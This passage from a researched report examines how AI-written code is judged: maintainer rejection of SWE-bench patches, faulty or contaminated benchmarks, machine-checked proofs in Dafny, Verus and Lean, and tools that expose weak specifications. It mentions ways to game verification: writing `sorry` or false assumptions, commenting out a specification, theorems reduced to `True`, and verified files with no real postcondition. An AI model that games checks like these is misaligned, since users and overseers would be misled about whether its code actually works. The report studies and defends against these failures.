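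The researchers had mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Those fixes are the benchmark's standard of correctness, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the code is wrong. To adjust for this, the researchers divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Before the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were only about a third to a half of their pass rates on the tests.

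Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for refusing a patch: it did not properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written by the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not really fix the problem. More of the refusals for Claude Opus 4 concerned only code quality. GPT-5's patches were noticeably lower in quality than those of the Claude models from the same year.

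Strictness about minor details doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and they rated about 85% of the human fixes at 80% or higher. When the researchers counted every patch rated at least 80% as a success, the AI models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The AI systems faced harder conditions than human contributors because each system had only one attempt, while a person can usually revise a refused patch. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run, and they may have recognized some of the human fixes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may well do better.

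### Tests that reject correct work

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one of those issues. This suggests that the tests rarely reject correct work, although the patches were not a random sample.

OpenAI reached a very different conclusion by auditing 138 tasks that its models kept failing. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of the faulty tasks mentioned earlier. At least six engineers reviewed each task in the audit. OpenAI found that 35.5% had tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution, 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults. One task in the second group came from a SymPy update that fixed three separate problems with a function. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered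 all three, so models that did exactly what the description asked still failed.

The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. The 362 tasks outside the audit could raise that figure, but probably not by as much, because a model that consistently solves a task can evidently pass its tests. This is compatible with the maintainers' result, since most failing patches may well be wrong even if a sizable minority of tasks are unfair, given that the unfair tasks are concentrated among those the best models still fail.

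OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the benchmark's problems or solutions during training. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the developers' fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. One Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, whose name was not in the description. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had such a parameter. The problem has probably grown since then. Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the text of 67 Django issues and asked it to write the official fixes. For 38 of the issues, it reproduced every changed line that was not already in the issue text.

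Contamination raises scores by making unfair tests easier to pass. It may also lower the measured share of passing patches that are wrong, because a model that remembers the developers' fix is less likely to write a wrong one. On private code that no model has seen, that share could be higher than any study of SWE-bench suggests.

OpenAI recommended that other companies switch to SWE-bench Pro. Almost at once, someone who had audited 100 random Pro problems with Claude's help objected that its tests were much worse, mostly because they were too lenient. One task asked for a way to register on a web forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. Another task's tests would fail a correct solution. The original developers had mistakenly written an "is not one of" condition that behaved exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied their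 tests from before they noticed.

By July 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation. It estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public Pro tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Teams of five engineers per task found 249. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

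Those percentages probably understate how many tests are too lenient. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which unfair tests produce in large numbers. When a lenient test accepts a wrong patch, no failure is recorded. This may be why the person who sampled problems at random found lenient tests so common.

### Why the rates differ

Here are the main results side by side. Every row concerns patches that had already passed the tests used to accept them.

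| Who checked | Patches | What counted against a patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three tools | It failed the developers' full test suite | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | It was certainly wrong on inspection (estimated from a sample) | 11.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | It failed strengthened tests | 19.8% |
| Aleithan | 251 from one agent | It looked wrong, incomplete or misplaced beside the developers' fix | 24.7% |
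| Ma and colleagues | Patches by Claude Opus 4.8 | It had a counterexample | About 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | It behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input | 29.6% |
| Four maintainers | Patches by five models | They would not have merged it | About half, after adjustment |

The 25 Django patches that didn't convert the password to text show how the same mistake could end up in different rows. A comparison with the developers' fix could expose them, and the strengthened tests did reject them. An inspector who had only the issue might call them undecided, because the issue doesn't cover passwords that are numbers. A maintainer who noticed the missing conversion might refuse the patch, or might decide that passwords are always text and merge it. A maintainer who didn't notice might still refuse it because of its style.

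The 29.6% figure is too high as an estimate of how often passing code misbehaves, since many of the differences are harmless or debatable. The maintainers' figure is also too high, because it includes code that works but is badly written. The 7.8% figure is too low because it covers only mistakes that existing tests could catch. On SWE-bench Verified, between a tenth and a quarter of passing patches probably misbehave, and the exact share depends on how much an issue's author can expect a programmer to infer.

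Some widely quoted figures count tasks instead of patches, and are much higher. As the previous section explained, 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that accept at least one deliberately altered fix. That doesn't mean 77% of AI-written patches are wrong, because an AI system may never make the mistake that the tests would miss. Such figures are still useful for judging the tests. *Veritas* (2026) applies a similar check to DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tests were handwritten to accept any working solution. The researchers removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solution, leaving it incomplete. On 36 of the 106 tasks they could use, at least one incomplete version still received full marks.

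## How AI writes code with a machine-checked proof

Many of the wrong patches in the previous section passed because no test used an input on which they failed. A proof covers every input that the specification permits. In verified code generation, also called vericoding, an AI system writes code together with a proof that the code meets a formal specification, and a verifier checks the proof. How much work the proof takes depends on the language, because only some verifiers can find much of the proof automatically.

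### The largest-number function in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Here is the largest-number function in Dafny, with everything the verifier needs:

```dafny
method Largest(numbers: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |numbers| > 0
  ensures best in numbers
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |numbers| ==> numbers[k] <= best
{
  best := numbers[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |numbers|
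    invariant 1 <= i <= |numbers|
    invariant best in numbers[..i]
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> numbers[k] <= best
  {
    if numbers[i] > best {
      best := numbers[i];
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the two `ensures` lines are the postcondition. `|numbers|` is the length of the list, `numbers[..i]` is its first `i` elements, and `==>` means "implies". Positions start at 0, so `numbers[0]` is the first element. The code does the same thing as the Python version but also keeps a count, `i`, of the numbers it has read.

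The three `invariant` lines are only for the proof. A loop invariant is a condition that holds when the loop starts and after every pass. These three require that `i` stays between 1 and the length of the list, that `best` occurs in the part of the list already read, and that nothing in that part exceeds `best`. A course file, University of Scranton's *SE 504 Spring 2025* (2025), uses the same conditions for an array. Debian's example requires only that `best` occurs somewhere in the whole list, which is also enough for the proof.

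A loop can run any number of times, so a verifier can't follow it pass by pass. According to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification*, all that Dafny has to go on when it analyzes the loop body is the invariants and the condition for continuing the loop. It uses them to derive three conditions that together cover every pass and match the steps of the earlier informal proof:

1. The invariants hold at the start. At that point `best` is the first number and `i` is 1, so the part already read is just that number. The precondition guarantees that it exists.
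2. Each pass preserves the invariants. If they hold before the loop reads another number, they still hold afterwards, whether or not that number replaces `best`.
3. The invariants imply the postcondition at the end. The loop stops when `i` is no longer less than the length of the list, and the invariant keeps it from being greater, so the two are equal. The part already read is now the whole list, and the invariants about `best` have become the two `ensures` lines.

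Dafny also proves that the method never reads past the end of the list and that the loop eventually stops, since each pass brings `i` one step closer to the list's length.

Dafny checks the conditions without the author writing out any of this reasoning. It turns them into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver called Z3, which searches for a counterexample, meaning values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. For example, when `numbers[i]` becomes the new `best`, a counterexample would need an earlier number larger than `numbers[i]`. But no earlier number exceeds the old `best`, which is smaller than `numbers[i]`, so no counterexample exists. Once the solver has ruled out every counterexample, the condition is proved.

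Suppose the author forgets the line `invariant best in numbers[..i]`. The code is still right, and the other two invariants still hold at the start and after each pass. But at the end, Dafny can conclude only that nothing in the list exceeds `best`. For the list 3, 9, 4, that would also be true if `best` were 100. Dafny reports that it can't prove the postcondition `best in numbers` and rejects a correct program. According to Dafny's guide, such errors occur mainly because the code and specification conflict or because the verifier isn't capable enough to find the proof. It can be hard to tell which has happened.

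Similarly, when one method calls another, Dafny relies on the second method's postconditions and ignores its code. In an example from the guide, a method computes absolute values, but its postcondition guarantees only that the result is at least 0. When checking a caller, Dafny therefore can't prove that the method returns 3 when given 3, even though it does. This makes more work for whoever writes the postconditions, but it lets Dafny check a large program one method at a time. An AI system can also rewrite a method without breaking its callers' proofs, as long as the method's precondition and postcondition stay the same.

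### What Dafny, Verus and Lean leave to the author

Verus is a verifier for Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Programmers add preconditions, postconditions and invariants to Rust code, and a solver looks for the proof, much as in Dafny. But the proof also has to account for the limits of a real machine. Rust's usual number types have a maximum, unlike Dafny's whole numbers, so a programmer verifying a function that adds up a list would have to show that the total never exceeds that maximum. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) notes that Verus also has separate types for specifications and for running code, which AI models often confuse.

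In Lean, the author writes the proof and a program called the kernel checks it. Commands called tactics fill in routine steps, but the author has to choose them. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two Lean versions of a function that finds the largest number in a list. One version compares the first number with the largest of the rest and keeps the greater. It takes three lines, and its proof takes about 20. The other is a single line that runs through the list, keeping the largest number so far. It is shorter but harder to verify, because the author must first prove a more general result about runs that start with any number.

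Lean proofs show their intermediate steps, which an AI model can use to find where it went wrong. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a solver, by contrast, handles only some kinds of proof and gives little indication of why it failed.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | A solver searches for the proof | A solver searches for the proof | A kernel checks the proof, and tactics fill in routine steps |
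| What the author adds | Invariants and occasional hints | Invariants and hints that also respect Rust's rules on memory and number sizes | The proof itself |
| What code results | A Dafny program, which compiles to other languages | Rust | A Lean program, which compiles to C |

Moreira's *Program verification* lists C#, Java and Go among the languages Dafny can compile to. A company could therefore use verified Dafny code inside ordinary software.

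### Generating, checking and repairing

AI systems seldom write a correct proof on the first try. Most of them work in a loop, and the one that Bursuc and colleagues used is typical:

1. The model receives a file that contains the specification, with gaps for the code and the proof.
2. It writes text to fill the gaps.
3. A script inserts the text into the original file, so that the model can't change the specification, and looks for tricks that would get around the verifier.
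4. The verifier checks the file. If it accepts the file and the script found no tricks, the task is finished.
5. Otherwise, the model receives the error messages and tries again. It can change the code, the proof or both.

For most tasks, the model had five attempts. If it left out the invariant that `best` occurs in the list, Dafny would report the postcondition it couldn't prove, and the model could add the invariant on its next attempt.

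The script has to search for tricks because proof languages let people leave parts of a proof unfinished while they work. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny, a programmer can tell the verifier to assume something false, from which anything follows. The script rejects both. The researchers also worried that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, so that the verifier would ignore the specification in between. No model tried this.

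With these tricks blocked, a wrong proof wastes time but doesn't let wrong code through. A verifier that works properly rejects every invalid proof, no matter who wrote it or how many attempts came before. With tests, by contrast, retrying nearly tripled the number of wrong patches accepted in the earlier invented example. Retrying against a verifier may still turn up code that satisfies a careless specification without doing what people want, but the fault then lies in the specification. P³ can let its main model hand the details of a proof to cheaper models, since Lean checks the finished work.

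Some models make much better use of error messages than others. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 15 rounds of repair. Google's Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over those rounds. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, stopped improving after about three and did no better than if it had started afresh each time. In *AxDafny* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher pass rate after five rounds than GPT-5.5 at its low effort setting did after 15.

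The kind of mistake a model makes depends on the language. In the AlgoVeri experiments, Gemini-3 Flash quickly fixed its syntax errors in Dafny and then worked on the logic. In Verus it kept making syntax and type errors, so the verifier often didn't get as far as the proof. In Lean it often cited theorems that don't exist, an error that Lean catches immediately.

Repair can also fail because the model chose code that is hard to reason about, as in the one-line Lean function. P³ has the model plan the code and the proof together before it writes either. One task was to delete an entry from a red-black tree, a data structure that has to stay balanced. An agent that settled on its code before the proof wrote 6,344 lines with one design and never finished, but it finished in 1,176 lines with a different design. With P³, the agent compared designs in outline and finished in 1,105 lines and about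 34 minutes.

### How often AI systems succeed

Success rates in this field measure how often a model produces code and a proof that the verifier accepts. If the rate is 80%, the verifier rejects the model's work in the other 20% of cases, and the user knows that there is no proof. The 20% is not the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, documentation and earlier benchmarks, and tested nine models on those that passed quality checks. AlgoVeri has only 77 tasks, all textbook algorithms, with equivalent specifications in each language.

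| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025: at least one of nine models succeeded | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025: best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| AlgoVeri, February 2026: Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| AlgoVeri, February 2026: GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

People usually quote the figures in the top row, but no single model achieved them all. The mix of tasks also differed between languages, so Dafny's lead over Lean could partly reflect easier tasks. AlgoVeri avoids this problem, and Dafny is still well ahead.

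Newer models did worse on AlgoVeri mainly because its tasks are harder. Most of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks have solutions of under 100 lines, and the model can often reason about one step at a time. To verify insertion into a red-black tree in AlgoVeri, the model has to show that the whole tree stays balanced. AlgoVeri also used an AI model to reject solutions that didn't use the requested algorithm. Without that filter, Gemini-3 Flash would have scored 55.8% in Dafny.

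Progress since then has been rapid. When Li, Yang and colleagues gave the AlgoVeri tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 in August 2026, it solved 39.0% of them in Lean with ordinary tools and 48.1% with P³. Better tools and a budget of up to $30 and three hours per task probably explain part of the improvement over February. On VERINA, a set of 189 Lean exercises, OpenAI's o3 proved 4.9% of the programs correct in a single try in 2025, and 64 rounds of feedback raised the best rate to only 20.1%. GPT-5.5 with P³ solved 77.2%, although it also had to write the code.

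The same models did much worse on tasks from real software. Li, Yang and colleagues took central functions from 108 open-source libraries and specified how they must work together. In a library that stores settings, for example, reading a setting must return the value last saved, and a high-priority value must override a low-priority one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 22.2%. In a related benchmark, *Vero* (2026), agents must build entire verified repositories. They get credit only if they prove every specification, since one missing proof may mean the code is wrong.

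CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks, also requires the model to write the specification. Starting from a description in English, the model writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a reference that it hadn't seen when writing. It then writes code and proves that the code meets the reference. In the original tests, in 2025, the best systems completed 1 task out of 161. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the exercise with newer agents, and the results for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 depend greatly on what counts as success:

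- It wrote a valid specification and proved that its code met it on 151 of 157 tasks, or 96.2%. (The other four tasks were impossible.)
- It proved its code correct against the reference specification on 70 of the 78 tasks where the reference was sound and the task was possible.
- It completed 59 of the 161 tasks under CLEVER's own rules.

The last figure is low mostly because of problems in the benchmark. The researchers found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. For 13 other tasks, the English description had a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. Two tasks were impossible because they depended on open mathematical conjectures. The 96.2% is good evidence that Claude Code can prove short programs correct, but weaker evidence that it understood what people wanted, because the agent itself was the main judge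 of whether its specifications were valid. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus on a version of CLEVER translated into a different programming style, so that result isn't comparable with the others.

The newest figures are in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (October 2026). Agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 proof tasks from VeriSoftBench, a 500-task benchmark in Lean. With FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved all 100 tasks when it ran through OpenAI's Codex, but only 67 to 70 when it ran through another program, OpenCode. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different success rates on the same tasks if they run it through different software.

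### From single functions to a C compiler

The largest test so far involved a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a machine. A faulty compiler can break programs whose source code is correct. CompCert is a C compiler that people wrote and verified in Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean. Its first verified version took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes how one expert and many AI agents moved CompCert to Lean in about six weeks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6-astra.

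The main theorem is that whenever the compiler succeeds, the assembly code it produces does only what the C program allows. A compiler that refused every program would also satisfy this theorem, so the researchers still needed tests to show that theirs was useful. Their compiler handled large programs such as the database SQLite, and the compiled programs ran about as fast as those from the original CompCert, though compiling took roughly twice as long.

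The agents had the original compiler, its specifications and its proofs, about 149,000 lines in all. But Rocq proofs don't run in Lean, and some of the definitions don't carry over. For example, CompCert uses an infinite sequence of events to describe a program that runs forever. Rocq can represent that sequence directly as data, but Lean can't. The agents replaced it with a function that takes a position and returns the event at that position, then proved that the reasoning that relied on the sequence still held.

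Agents working at the same time could easily have built on one another's mistakes, so the team split the work into stages. Agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs for later. Other agents then compared the translation with the original. Their first review found 1,091 theorems whose statements had become just `True`. Lean had accepted them because `True` is a valid statement and very easy to prove. Without the review, the agents could have proved all 1,091 without establishing anything about the compiler. Review and repair accounted for about 59% of all the text the agents processed, far more than the proofs did.

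The project then had 4,908 proofs to complete. An agent worked on up to four related proofs at a time, and the project kept each one that Lean accepted, even if the agent failed at the others. When the expert stopped this automatic stage, 471 proofs were left. The expert then opened a separate session for each file, allowed more time, and told the agents to finish. In two cases, the problem was a mistake in the translation. One theorem about decimal-point arithmetic had lost two of its assumptions, and the agents showed this by proving that it was false for particular numbers.

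The expert sent 1,071 messages during the project, 951 of them to organize the work, for example by assigning tasks or scheduling reviews, and 117 to ask about technical matters or approve proposals. Only three contained a suggested technical solution. An agent corrected one of these, and the other two concerned the part of the compiler that decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory. The agents wrote the definitions and proofs, about 392,000 lines of Lean. But people had done the hardest part of specifying the compiler years earlier, when they decided what C programs mean and what a correct translation is.

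A further experiment gives better evidence that agents can write new verified code. The researchers gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours to make the Lean compiler produce faster programs while keeping the main theorem proved. It designed three new optimizations, wrote them and proved them correct without help. On 29 test programs, the compiled code took 11.7% less time to run than code from the original CompCert. When the model had the same time to improve the Rocq version, the reduction was 2.3%, although a single trial of each can't show that Lean caused the difference. The Lean work changed 2,833 lines but left the main theorem the same. Anyone who was satisfied with the theorem before could rely on the new compiler's translations without reading those lines, and would need to measure only what the theorem doesn't cover, such as speed.

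## When a proof is accepted but the specification says too little

A proof guarantees little if the specification is vacuous, because wrong programs satisfy it too. The CompCert theorems that had become `True` would also have held for a compiler that didn't work. A specification that does require something can still be inadequate, as weaker versions of the largest-number example show.

### Weakening the largest-number specification

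The Dafny version of the largest-number function has two postconditions, that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it. If the author leaves out both, Dafny still checks that the program never reads past the end of the list and that its loops stop, but it doesn't check the result, so a program that always returns 0 would pass.

Suppose instead that the only postcondition is "the result is at least 0". A verifier would still accept the program that always returns 0. It would also accept the old version of the function, which started with `best = 0` and wrongly returned 0 for the list [−5, −2]. It would reject the corrected function, because the right answer for that list, −2, is below 0.

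"No element exceeds the result" is a better attempt. It forbids a result of 0 for the list 3, 9, 4, so code that always returns 0 no longer passes. But it allows 100 for that list and 0 for the list −5, −2, although neither result is in its list. The old version satisfies this specification on every list, so an AI system could deliver the original bug with a valid proof.

Here is what a verifier would decide about four programs, provided that each comes with the invariants its proof needs:

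| Postcondition | Always returns 0 | Returns the first element | Old version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The result is at least 0 | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| No element exceeds the result | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| The result is in the list | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| The result is in the list, and no element exceeds it | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

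A careless precondition can also make a specification too weak. If the precondition required every number in the list to be positive, the old version would satisfy even the full postcondition, but the proof would not cover the lists on which that version fails. If the precondition contradicted itself, no input would meet it, and every program would satisfy the specification.

AI models can easily write conditions that exclude nothing. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a check that a list's length is at least 0. This is true of every list, so the check passes whether or not the program is faulty.

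### Two pipelines that produced verified code

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" rate hides three separate questions:

- Did the verifier accept the file?
- Does the code's postcondition refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

The middle question arises because some AI systems write the specification and the code as separate pieces. Nothing then forces the code to use the specification, as in this example, which resembles one of theirs:

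```dafny
predicate IsLargest(numbers: seq<int>, best: int) {
  best in numbers &&
  forall k :: 0 <= k < |numbers| ==> numbers[k] <= best
}

method Largest(numbers: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |numbers| > 0
{
  best := 0;
}
```

`IsLargest` completely and correctly defines the largest number, but the method never uses it, so Dafny accepts the file. If the author added the line `ensures IsLargest(numbers, best)`, Dafny would reject the file.

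To see how often this happens, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a pipeline, published by other researchers in 2025, in which an AI model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and Dafny translates it into Python. The team used Claude Opus 4.7 to write ten programs for each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that didn't refer to a separate specification, and only 1.9% had one that did. On two other sets of Python problems, 2.7% and 2.3% of accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification.

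The 1.9% figure does not measure how many programs have a meaningful specification. A postcondition can be exact without referring to a separate definition. For example, the Dafny function in the previous section states both requirements directly on the method, so it would fail this check. A program could also pass by referring to a definition that is always true.

The 94.7% is harder to discount, but the prompt made it likely. It included an example method with no postcondition, only some sample inputs with expected results, and Claude followed that example. Dafny assumes those expected results are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The experiment therefore shows that a pipeline can reach a nearly perfect verification rate with almost no specifications. It doesn't show that the model fails to write postconditions when asked.

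Such a rate is weak evidence that the programs work. Vempaty and colleagues' test results imply that at least 106 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed HumanEval's own tests, and at least 355 (22%) failed a larger set of tests for the same problems.

The team's own pipeline checks the specification more strictly. Its AI agents divide a problem into components, write a specification and code for each, and revise the work until Dafny accepts it. The pipeline counts a component as verified only if its postcondition refers to the specification, and it also runs each component on the examples in the problem description. Dafny then translates the result into Rust. Even so, some programs whose components had all passed these checks failed tests that the agents hadn't seen: 124 out of 1,080 (11.48%) on a set of simple tasks and 229 out of 1,545 (14.82%) on problems from LeetCode, a website for programming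 practice.

A weak specification could explain these failures, but so could several other faults. Dafny might have translated a correct program into incorrect Rust, or the code that supplies the test inputs might have corrupted them. Components that were each correct might have been combined incorrectly. A test's expected answer might have been wrong, or the program might have run out of time or memory. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, so the 11.48% and 14.82% do not measure how often specifications were inadequate.

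These figures could also underestimate how often specifications say too little, because a program can be correct even if its specification is weak. The corrected function for finding the largest number would pass every hidden test even with no postcondition. Measuring whether a specification is adequate requires testing the specification itself.

### Trying wrong answers on a specification

A postcondition relates an input to a result, so people can test it without running the program. If a program should return the largest number in a list, a good postcondition accepts 7 and rejects 8 for the list 5, 3, 7. The postcondition "no element exceeds the result" accepts both, so it is too weak.

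Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, automated this while they built a benchmark of 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, a site for programming contests. An AI agent had drafted most of the specifications, in Verus, and at least two experts had reviewed each one. The team then tested the postconditions as follows:

1. For each problem, an AI model wrote a program that generates valid inputs, and a verified solution supplied the right answer for each input.
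2. The researchers collected wrong answers for the same inputs. Some came from faulty versions of the solution, which an AI model or a mutation tool had produced. Others were right answers that a script had altered, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list.
3. A tool called Post2Exe translated the postcondition into an ordinary program that takes an input and an answer and either accepts or rejects the answer.
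4. The researchers ran that program on the wrong answers, about 2,250 per problem on average. If it accepted any of them, the postcondition was too weak.

Post2Exe could translate 854 of the postconditions, and it found 60 of them too weak. One was for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each position to be −1 or at least 0, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

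Post2Exe could not translate the other 152 postconditions, mostly because they covered unlimited ranges of values, which no program can check one by one. Reviewers examined these by hand and found 13 more that were too weak. In one problem, the program must work out how many burgers of two sizes would use up a given supply of tomato and cheese slices, and return an empty list if no combination works. The specification required that a combination exist whenever the answer contained two numbers, but it required nothing when the list was empty, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

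The solutions to these problems had already passed the websites' own tests, so the weak postconditions had not let a faulty program into the benchmark. They would matter more if someone later asked an AI system for a faster solution and relied on the verifier to catch its mistakes.

Vempaty and colleagues applied the same checks to their own specifications, using the 1,316 LeetCode programs that had a complete proof and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (40.7%) met all of the benchmark's requirements, which include a precondition equivalent to the reference one and a postcondition that correctly accepts or rejects every sample answer. The other 781 presumably fell short because of their specifications, since they had passed the tests and their proofs had been accepted. If so, inadequate specifications were much more common in that pipeline than one would infer from the 14.82%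 failure rate, and most of them accompanied code that had passed the tests.

Competitive programmers are another source of revealing test cases. On Codeforces, a contestant can try to break someone else's solution by finding an input on which it fails, which is called a hack. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, combined these hacks with the site's official tests to judge AI-written specifications for 581 problems. Their tests fall into four groups: valid inputs, invalid inputs, right answers and wrong answers. A specification has to accept everything that is valid or right and reject everything else. (Researchers call these two requirements completeness and soundness, but Agarwal and colleagues and Xie and colleagues use the two words in opposite senses.)

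GPT-5.3 Codex wrote specifications that accepted every valid input and right answer for 76.6% of the problems, but only 57.8% of its specifications also rejected every invalid input and wrong answer. About a quarter of the specifications that accepted all the correct examples therefore also accepted something they should have rejected. Programmers who check a specification only against examples of correct behavior would miss all of these errors.

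Writing a specification also seems to be harder for AI models than writing the program. Among the problems on which Agarwal and colleagues could compare the two tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex got the specification wrong for 187, but it wrote a Python program that solved 153 of those. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for 57.2%.

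Feedback may help models write correct specifications much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 22.6% of the problems in VeriContest, where it had a single attempt. It did so for 77.8% of the problems in Verus-SpecGym, where it could run the verifier, try a draft on three sample cases and revise it. The benchmarks contain different problems and apply different standards, so feedback may not account for the whole difference.

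Having an AI model check the specification would take less work than testing it. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of 191 that had failed a test. A model that misinterprets a problem when writing a specification may well make the same mistake when checking it. Still, it caught most of the faults, so this kind of review could be useful before the tests, even if it can't replace them.

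Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that tests of a specification, like tests of code, can't rule out every error. Post2Exe also failed to translate 18.0% of the postconditions for hard LeetCode problems, where mistakes are presumably more likely, compared with 5.3% for easy ones.

A proof can avoid this limit if a reference specification already exists. Ye and colleagues first try to prove that an AI-written specification is equivalent to the reference, and they use tests only if the proof attempt fails. If the specification then passes the tests, they report that equivalence "might hold". But new software usually has no reference specification, and an existing one can also be wrong. Sosso and colleagues found that about half of the reference specifications in CLEVER were wrong.

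### Altering the program to see whether the proof breaks

Mutation can reveal weak specifications as well as weak tests, and it doesn't require a reference or a list of right answers. Amaral and colleagues built MutDafny, which makes small changes to a Dafny program and then runs the verifier. If someone changes the starting value in the largest-number function to 0 and the file still verifies, the specification is probably missing something.

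The tool produced 118,458 altered versions of 794 programs. On average, the verifier rejected 82% of the altered versions of a program. Amaral and colleagues randomly chose 24 files and inspected the 284 alterations that the verifier had accepted in methods with postconditions. Of these, 77 pointed to a total of five weak specifications, and 157 had not changed what the program does. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about the other 50. The inspection took one person eight hours.

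Four of the five weak specifications came from programs that AI models had written for an earlier study. One method was supposed to return every element that two arrays share. Its postcondition required every element of the result to be in both arrays but didn't require the result to include every shared element. When MutDafny deleted the lines that add elements to the result, the method still passed verification, because an empty result has no elements that could violate the postcondition.

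Specifications that experts write for large systems can have the same fault. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers examined IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers. IronFleet's code carried out each request only once, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers removed the code that discards repeated requests, and the faulty version still verified.

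A specification may be weak even if Dafny rejects every altered version of the program. Suppose the largest-number function had no postcondition but kept its loop invariants. If MutDafny changed the starting value to 0, Dafny would reject the file because `best` would no longer satisfy its invariant. The specification would appear to have caught the mistake, although it permits any result. MutDafny can also miss a weakness if none of its small changes exposes it.

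Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, replaces the hint with evidence that anyone can recheck. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a little Dafny code that calls the method twice on the same input and asserts that the two results are equal. Dafny ignores the method's code here, so it can prove the results equal only if the postconditions allow only one result. The proof succeeds with the full postcondition of the largest-number function, but fails with "no element exceeds the result", because one call could return 9 for the list 3, 9, 4 and the other could return 100.

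To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert looks for a second program that also meets it and an input on which the two programs give different results. A failed proof isn't enough evidence, since Dafny may just need a hint. One method was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large, but its only postcondition was that the result is at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the whole method with one that returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returned 462.

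Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks. It produced evidence of strength or weakness for 3,570 of them, and the team assessed the rest separately. In total, 3,323 specifications, or 85%, were weak. The 85% isn't a general rate for AI-written specifications, because the larger benchmark was built by asking an AI model for both a weak and a strong specification of each problem. Even among the specifications that this benchmark labeled strong, 252 of the 359 in single-method files were weak.

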